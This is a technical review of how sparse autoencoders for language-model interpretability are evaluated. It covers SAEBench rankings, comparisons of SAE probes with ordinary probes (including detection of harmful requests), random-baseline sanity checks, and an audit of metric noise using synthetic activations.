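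A design's rank on loss recovered is a poor predictor of its rank on SAEBench's other metrics. Below an L0 of 100, the order on loss recovered from best to worst is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal, ReLU. Matryoshka is fifth on this list but first on absorption, and P-anneal consistently beats Gated on absorption despite ranking below it on loss recovered. Apart from Matryoshka and ReLU, the designs are often hard to distinguish on SAEBench, even though the papers introducing them reported clear gains in reconstruction.

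Training details can also reverse a result. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved the ReLU training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. Karvonen and colleagues think the early result came from the large number of latents in those SAEs that never fired. Rankings of designs therefore also depend on how well each one was trained.

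### How far to trust Matryoshka's lead

Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, two of the four developers of Matryoshka SAEs, also helped lead SAEBench. More importantly, Bussmann and colleagues used the benchmark's metrics to settle details of the design. They compared versions with three, five and ten nested subsets on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They chose five because three did worse on absorption and SCR, despite better reconstruction, and ten did clearly worse on reconstruction and automated interpretability, despite slightly less absorption. The other designs in the suite had standardised settings, which probably gave Matryoshka some advantage, but hardly enough to explain a difference between 0.05 and 0.49.

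The five wins are also less independent than they appear, because first letters, professions, product categories and languages are all broad concepts, which Matryoshka training is designed to protect. SAEBench has to use broad concepts because they are the ones with labelled data. Its supervised metrics therefore examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, and are of little help to someone looking for a rare and specific concept.

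Artificial data provides a partial check on SAEBench's results because its true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds the same pattern as SAEBench, with Matryoshka SAEs recovering the true features best despite poor reconstruction. But about two-thirds of the features in its data belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with a general one, and Matryoshka SAEs are designed for such hierarchies. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for their Matryoshka design on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where the board state supplies the right answers. SAEBench itself found no Matryoshka advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M.

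A different design wins when quality is measured by consistency across training runs. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for consistency as a goal of SAE research, trained the same seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with two random seeds each and found that TopK's latents matched most closely between runs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the related criticism that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful ones will appear in every training run. A researcher who wants to publish a finding about a particular latent might reasonably care more about consistency than about absorption.

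Matryoshka SAEs remain the best design for limiting absorption. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) introduces a training method to reduce absorption and splitting, but claims the lowest rates only among methods with high reconstruction quality, and it excludes Matryoshka SAEs from that group.

### The effects of width and sparsity

A wider SAE has room for more concepts, but it doesn't do better on every metric. As width grows from 4k to 65k latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve for every design. Absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fall for most designs but generally rise for Matryoshka.

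Feature splitting would explain this. An SAE with 4,096 latents may have one latent for gender, while one with 65,536 may have separate latents for "she", "Mrs" and dozens of names. Each of these is easy to describe, which helps automated interpretability, but removing 20 of them no longer removes gender.

Removing 20 latents takes out 0.5% of the smallest SAE but only 0.03% of the largest, which could explain some of the fall in SCR but not all of it. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number removed from 5 to 500, most designs still did worse at the larger width. The same test complicates their claim that only Matryoshka improves at separating concepts as it grows, because ReLU's SCR score also rose between 16k and 65k, although from a very low level.

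The wide SAEs may also have had too little training. Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens regardless of width, so at an L0 of 40, the average latent was active about 4.9 million times in a 4k SAE but only about 305,000 times in a 65k SAE. Longer training might improve the wide SAEs on some metrics, but it probably wouldn't fix their absorption, which the team had earlier found to increase with training time. Gemma Scope's SAEs, which had far more training, also show worse absorption, SCR and TPP at larger widths.

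No level of sparsity is best for everything either. A low L0 often helps automated interpretability, while a high L0 improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP, and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be highest in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but RAVEL and TPP scores are highest above 400, far outside the range that most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in each active latent.

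These effects can easily mislead someone who compares two designs at a single setting. If one SAE has an L0 of 60 and the other 120, the second may win on TPP only because it is less sparse. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, against baselines trained the same way.

### What the baselines show

SAEBench includes a few methods that aren't SAEs, which help to show how much a high score is worth.

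In sparse probing, the simplest alternative to a latent is a single coordinate of the residual stream. A classifier trained on the best of the 2,304 coordinates at layer 12 has an accuracy of 0.65. All the SAEs beat this by a good margin, so a latent is a better unit for finding concepts than a raw coordinate. But the comparison favors SAEs, because the widest ones offer 28 times as many candidates to choose from and an ordinary linear probe would use all 2,304 coordinates together.

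The second baseline is PCA, fitted to 200 million activations, with each of its 2,304 components treated as a latent. It reconstructs activations perfectly because it only rotates them, and nearly all its components are active on every token. A method can therefore get a perfect reconstruction score without separating anything. On sparse probing, the SAEs' lead over PCA is much larger with five latents than with one. If the goal is one readable unit per concept, SAEs improve on this much older method by less than one might hope.

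SAEs do best against baselines on automated interpretability. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions predict when a Gemma Scope SAE latent will fire much better than they predict the activity of PCA components, individual residual-stream dimensions or the model's own neurons.

As an upper reference point for RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions for each fact, without an SAE. It scored 0.87. The example SAE in the table scored 0.584, and Chanin measured about 0.70 for Gemma Scope's SAEs at the same layer. Changing nothing scores 0.5, so the Gemma Scope SAEs achieve a little over half of the supervised method's improvement. The SAEs' directions don't explain the whole gap, because the supervised method also had more parameters and ten passes through the training data instead of two. Its score still shows that the model's activations allow much cleaner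 edits than these latents provide.

The team reports that baselines beat SAEs on some tasks. On those tasks, the design that ranks first among the seven is only the best SAE, and someone who just wants to do the task would do better with a baseline.

### Why there is no overall score

SAEBench doesn't combine its eight metrics into one number. Karvonen and colleagues argue that users have different priorities, that the metrics differ in scale and noise, and that any weighting would be arbitrary and hide the trade-offs.

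A plain average counts a gain of 0.02 the same on every metric. That gain would more than double the example SAE's TPP score of 0.019, but it is impossible on loss recovered, where the SAE already scores 0.990. The average would mostly reflect the metrics with the widest spread, regardless of their importance.

Counting wins has the same weakness, since "five out of eight" weights every metric equally. RAVEL, SCR and TPP all measure how well an SAE separates concepts, so that quality counts three times and reconstruction only once. BatchTopK is the better choice for accurate reconstructions at low L0, despite the count. For finding broad concepts and removing them cleanly, the best choice in the suite is a 65k Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 to 150, mainly because its absorption is very low.

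## Sparse autoencoder probes against ordinary probes and random baselines

Someone with labelled examples of a concept can train a probe on SAE latents instead of on the model's activations. In several studies that compared these SAE probes with ordinary ones on the same data, the ordinary probes usually did at least as well, on both Llama and Gemma 2. Other studies compare normal SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE, or the whole language model, is random. Some of these random versions score almost as high on standard metrics, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned.

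### What makes a baseline fair

A baseline is a simpler method whose score shows how well one can do without the method under test. The comparison is informative only if both methods use the same labelled examples and the same parts of each text, and are tuned with equal effort.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues show how much SAE probes can gain from reading more of a text than the ordinary probes they are compared with. The ordinary probes read the activation at the last token. SAE probes that also read only the last token beat them on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text, as in an earlier study by Anthropic researchers that favoured SAEs, they beat the ordinary probes on 19.6%.

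Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the ordinary probes access to the whole text too. The new probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and scores a text with activations $h_t$ as

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{h_j \cdot q}}$$

Here $v$ detects the concept and $q$ determines how much each token counts. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%, which means that more than half of its apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

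A random baseline should match the SAE in size, data, sparsity and training, except for the learning whose contribution the researcher wants to measure.

### Probes on 113 datasets

An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain information about a concept that the activations lack. An SAE probe can only outperform an ordinary probe by making the useful information easier to find. This should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit noise than an ordinary linear probe, which has 3,584 weights for Gemma-2-9B.

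Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences, spam and the sport an athlete plays. Most of the texts come from existing datasets, whereas AxBench used texts written by language models. A linear probe also beat the best SAE method on AxBench (0.940 to 0.917).

The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. The team selected latents for each dataset much as SAEBench's sparse probing does, but trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings.

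The team then asked whether someone who already had the five baselines would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B \cup S\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } B\big)$$

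The gain from adding an SAE probe to the candidates can be negative. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation but 0.87 on the test set, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89. Choosing the probe with the higher validation score then means using the SAE probe, which lowers the test score by 0.02.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slightly lower average |
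| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Below logistic regression on average |
| Shifted texts | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Often below logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so it is unreliable for choosing the best method. The team therefore compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

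A single latent recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the texts were shifted by translating them into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The latent generalised poorly despite having a readable label, which refers to living rooms and parlours but doesn't mention that the latent is limited to some languages.

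A few choices in the study could have biased the result. The team chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which slightly favours the baselines. They also chose the SAEs and the number of latents partly from test scores, which slightly favours the SAEs. Adding several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one is selected because it scored well on the validation data by chance, but the SAE probes also trailed when the team compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline.

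On Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different public release, SAE probes again gave no average improvement with standard, scarce, imbalanced or noisy data, although they did unusually well on a few datasets. The team ran the test with shifted texts only on Gemma.

They also tested SAEBench's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the 113 datasets. Newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks. It also describes the study's results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post from a few months earlier.

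SAE probes did outperform the baselines on safety-related datasets in a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which Kantamneni and colleagues discuss. Those probes used every latent and every token, while the baselines used a single token. The SAE probes also converted each latent to 0 or 1, which lowered scores when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

### Finding faults in the data

The best result for SAEs across the 113 datasets came from CoLA, a badly labeled collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in a million-latent SAE seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but CoLA labeled many of those sentences grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them.

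On those disputed sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression. This makes sense because the SAE learned the latent without CoLA's labels and so couldn't learn their mistakes. Over all the sentences, though, the three methods were about equally accurate. Someone could also find the mislabelled sentences with logistic regression, by reading the examples where it most confidently predicted the opposite label.

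A second dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. The SAE latent that best separated the two fired mostly on punctuation, which led the team to notice that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts often ended in a space. Again, they could have found this without an SAE, because the ordinary classifier also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. SAEs are still convenient for this work because sites like Neuronpedia already have labels and examples for each latent.

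### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built Gemma Scope, ran a similar comparison on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful requests.

The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples, with the test examples drawn from other sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and those in the test set did not appear in training. Some innocent requests contained harmful wording, such as a request to put a harmful-sounding text in capital letters. A probe that had learned only the training jailbreaks, or only the alarming words, would fail on these examples.

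Smith and colleagues found that SAE probes with five or more latents were almost perfect on texts like the training data but got worse on new texts, where the ordinary probe stayed close to perfect. The best single latent did worse than the ordinary probe even on familiar texts. The researchers had expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar texts but thought a probe with a few latents might hold up better on new ones.

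The SAEs' training data accounted for part of the gap. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the instruction-tuned model, which AxBench also used, were trained on ordinary web-style text formatted as user messages rather than on the model's own conversations. Further training on conversations made single latents noticeably better at detecting harmful requests, but they still didn't match the ordinary probe.

The SAE probes helped to clean the data by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them slightly favoured the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

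After this and other negative results, the team gave basic SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model, suggesting hypotheses and debugging datasets. They also say that ordinary probes did well enough to monitor deployed models using little compute.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who also worked on SAEBench, disputed part of this interpretation, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. The experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which may not be true. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept.

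Marks's objection about what probing can prove seems right. The comparison gives both methods labels for exactly the concept of interest, which removes the SAE's main advantage. Marks thinks a better test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Choosing latents this way could remove a known bias, such as the link between gender and profession in SAEBench's SCR test, without any texts labelled by gender. But Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so success there is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared.

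### SAEs trained on untrained models

If an SAE metric measures what a language model has learned, it should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the original token embeddings, and others randomised those too. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared.

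In the automated interpretability test, a language model used each latent's label to judge whether highlighted words had activated that latent. For the largest model, AUROC was about the same for the trained and random versions, and only the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones.

A random network can do this well because it still processes the same word consistently. An SAE can learn a latent that fires on "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will accurately predict its activations, even though it describes the text rather than anything the model learned.

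Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two cases. For each latent, they computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$, and then the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With logarithms in base 2, a latent that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, since the control also had high entropy, but entropy and interpretability scores together are more informative than either alone.

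Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check in SAEBench, with trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. Sparse probing and SCR clearly separated the two. Automated interpretability separated them only slightly, in line with the results on Pythia's larger models. The untrained model scored higher on TPP.

The TPP result may have the same cause as the interpretability result. If each latent stands for one word, removing "dental" and "teeth" will damage the dentist probe without affecting the attorney probe, which earns a high TPP score. TPP is one of Matryoshka's five wins, but a metric that gives higher scores on an untrained model is a poor reason to prefer one SAE design. Sparse probing and SCR pass this check, which shows that their scores depend on what the language model has learned, but not that the scores separate good SAEs from mediocre ones on the same model.

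### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their first baseline freezes the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains the encoder. The second freezes the encoder directions at random values and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

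The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
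| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", citing scores of 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the baseline RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen SAE scores 0.126 lower than the trained SAE on five-latent probing, and the frozen decoder's RAVEL score is only 0.054 above the 0.5 that changing nothing would get.

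The paper's significance tests also favour the trained SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each SAE had three seeds, which is too few to conclude that the scores in the remaining comparisons are equal. Some of the close RAVEL results are also uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509, so none of them could edit facts much better than doing nothing.

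The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so it's not surprising that those two scores fall little. Freezing the encoder is a harder test. The frozen-encoder baseline had a probing score of 0.638, about what SAEBench found for a single raw coordinate of the residual stream (0.65), and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

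The soft-frozen decoder has a lot of room to learn as well. A direction $d$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $d_0$. Training can choose $v$ freely, so the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is almost certain to be too far from any given feature for the latent to *match* it, which is correct, but a partial match can still be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681. With directions fully frozen it was about 0.56, so even a small amount of learning in the decoder seems to matter.

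The experiment still gives serious reason to doubt the metrics. An SAE whose decoder directions must stay within 37 degrees of random ones gets the same RAVEL score as an unrestricted SAE, and its latents are almost as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90). RAVEL may fail to separate the two because it uses thousands of labelled examples to choose which latents to edit. One-latent probing has a similar problem, since the best of 73,728 candidates will often fit a concept fairly well by chance. A probing score of 0.70 for a new SAE shows very little on its own, because an SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.69.

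Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The setup has 32 features per dimension and no hierarchy among them, so it may be unusually hard for Matryoshka SAEs.

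But Matryoshka also ranked last of the four on the hierarchical data from *SynthSAEBench*, where it had earlier ranked first. The team reused its own training settings there, which may explain the reversal. TopK's advantage disappeared on real Gemma activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

The tests on real activations covered ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but not Matryoshka. They also didn't measure absorption, where Matryoshka has its largest lead. Testing a Matryoshka SAE with a frozen decoder would show how much of Matryoshka's low absorption comes from the directions the SAE learns and how much from the nested training of the encoder alone.

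## How large a score difference must be to support a ranking

If two SAEs get nearly the same score on a metric, running the metric again may reverse their order. Even a repeatable gap can mislead if the metric measures something other than quality. Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench tests whether scores repeat, distinguish one SAE from another, and track the quality they are meant to measure. SCR and TPP did badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and they account for two of Matryoshka's five wins. The audit didn't cover Matryoshka's lead on absorption, but that lead looks far too large to be noise. The biggest gaps on AxBench do too, but some of the smaller ones don't.

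### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on the same public SAE, the Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the evaluation itself (reseed noise).

Suppose someone now scores two SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for that uncertainty. At the usual 95% level, the minimum reliable difference is

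$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For sparse probing with one latent, $s$ is 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is about 0.035. If two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.74, the difference could easily be noise, but a difference between 0.72 and 0.76 would exceed the minimum.

The table gives the average score of the 65k SAE, then the minimum reliable difference for that SAE and three others. The differences are calculated from Chanin's standard deviations, which are rounded to three decimal places, so the smallest differences are approximate.

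| Metric | Average score | Gemma-2-2B, 65k | Gemma-2-2B, 16k | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | 0.012 | – | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
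| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The least noisy metric, sae-probes, was added to SAEBench after publication. It is a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

RAVEL's low noise is a little misleading, because its cause and isolation scores each vary by almost 0.02 between runs while their average varies by only 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in opposite directions, so a run that changes the intended fact more often also disturbs the other facts more often.

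TPP is the noisiest metric relative to the size of its scores. With 20 latents, the setting used in SAEBench's ranking of designs, the 65k SAE averages 0.045 and the minimum reliable difference is 0.063. Even a score twice as high would not be good evidence that another SAE is better.

The last two columns come from SAEs for other model families. Chanin writes that the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two across the four SAEs, but the full results show much wider variation. For TPP with 50 latents, the standard deviation is 0.025 on the 16k Gemma SAE and 0.003 on the Llama SAE. A threshold measured on one SAE is therefore only a rough guide to the threshold for another. RAVEL has no values for GPT-2 or Llama because SAEBench's version contains data only for Gemma-2-2B.

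Running the evaluation several times and averaging reduces the noise. With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

A score difference must be about 2.3$s$ to support a ranking with three runs, and about 1.5$s$ with five. Chanin's paper gives 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$, which are lower than its formula implies.

Repeating runs with new seeds can't show whether a ranking depends on the choice of datasets. Over five runs each, the 16k Gemma SAE averages 0.756 on one-latent sparse probing and the 65k Gemma SAE averages 0.722. The gap of 0.034 is well above the five-run threshold, so it would probably appear again in new runs. Yet both SAEs score 0.763 on sae-probes, which is meant to measure the same ability. The narrower SAE may just suit the five datasets in the original metric.

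### Separating one SAE from another

A metric can give consistent scores when repeated and still score every SAE about the same. To test for this, Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents per token, and one of each with 100. Chanin trained each SAE on 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 checkpoints of it during training.

For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of the same SAE. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs differ from each other only as much as a single SAE fluctuates during training. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for one-latent sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL, 1.8 for automated interpretability and below 2 for TPP with 10 latents.

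Most scores rose over the training checkpoints, but SCR and TPP with 500 latents fell for all four SAEs, as if training had made the SAEs worse. With 10 latents, TPP rose for all four, while SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but neither Matryoshka SAE.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad metric. That assumes training improves an SAE in every respect, which may not be true, since Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption gets worse with more training. A metric sensitive to absorption might well fall for BatchTopK and hold steady for Matryoshka, as SCR did with 10 latents. This doesn't explain why SCR with 500 latents fell for Matryoshka too.

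These four SAEs were deliberately different. Researchers more often compare small changes to one design, so Chanin also trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested subsets each training step used. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds. Chanin then split the variation in each metric into three parts and calculated the share due to the variant:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

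$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the variants' averages, $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance between checkpoints in one run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded it. Three of these measure reconstruction, and one is the share of latents that ever fire. The others are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. For one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds, but Chanin notes that this would happen 38% of the time if the best variant were picked at random, so that count is weak evidence by itself.

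Training noise is a bigger problem for SAEBench's ranking than reseed noise. The minimum reliable difference applies to two particular SAEs. A claim that one *design* is better must also allow for variation between training runs, which that threshold leaves out. SAEBench's released suite has 126 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one for each combination of seven designs, three widths and six sparsities, so it doesn't repeat any training run. Comparing designs across widths and sparsities is still a kind of repeated test, so a lead at most of them is much stronger evidence than a lead at a single setting.

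Chanin also measured how similarly the metrics rank the SAEs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. The correlation between pairs of metrics averaged 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. On the variants, even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of sparse probing had a correlation of −0.4. Each correlation is based on only four SAEs, and the variants may be about equally good, in which case they have no true order. Either way, these metrics are of little use for choosing between such similar SAEs.

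### Synthetic activations with known features

*SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, gets around the lack of known features in real models by using artificial activations. Its standard version has 16,384 features, each a direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. To produce an activation $a$, a program decides which features are present, gives each a strength $c_i$, and adds them up with a constant $b$:

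$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

About 34 features are present at a time, and some are far more common than others. The hierarchical features form 128 trees, and two specific features under the same general one, such as two breeds of dog, never appear together. The SAE receives only the sums and must learn the directions from them. It has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real models probably have too few latents as well.

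After training, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) shows how well the SAE has done. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over the $L$ latents:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ and $d_i$ is its partner, both of length 1. An SAE that found 4,096 features exactly would score 1. A second measure, F1, checks whether each latent fires when, and only when, its feature is present. A latent can have nearly the right direction and still have a low F1 because it fires too often.

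Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at several sparsities, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, except at low L0, where many of their latents never fired. The Matryoshka SAEs' F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974. The supervised probe therefore outperforms SAEs even when every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume. This makes it harder to attribute SAEs' weak probing results to Gemma 2 alone.

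Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern from Matryoshka SAEs, with the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, reconstruction improved while MCC and F1 got worse. The SAE was using accidental overlaps between features to copy the activation. Reconstruction error separated SAEs better than almost any other metric in Chanin's audit, but an SAE can score well on it while recovering the features poorly.

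The main weakness of synthetic data is that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap. Matryoshka still led when the correlations and tree depth were changed, which partly reduces the concern that the hierarchy was built to suit it. But ordinary ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely. Korznikov and colleagues also found that Matryoshka ranked last among four designs on this data when they used their own training settings.

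### Which metrics track the true features

Chanin used the synthetic activations to check three of SAEBench's metrics. The test scored 35 SAEs, from five designs at seven sparsities, on artificial versions of each metric's tasks. A sparse probing task, for example, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with MCC. This correlation should be high if better SAEs score higher on the metric.

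| Metric | Correlation with MCC, by number of latents |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1), 0.76 (4), 0.49 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10), 0.46 (100), 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10), −0.15 (100), −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, although many of its scores are close to the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

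With 10 latents, a perfect SAE that Chanin made from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, though SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin also reports that the 10-latent correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on altered versions of the data, and considers this range too wide to be due to chance. I would be wary of that claim on its own, because each correlation comes from five SAEs, and with so few, even 0.90 isn't significant at the 5% level.

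TPP did not pass both tests at either setting. With 10 latents it rises during training but has no relation to MCC, while with 500 it tracks MCC but falls during training. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because 500 latents are 12% of a synthetic SAE and only 1.5% of the SAEs in the training runs.

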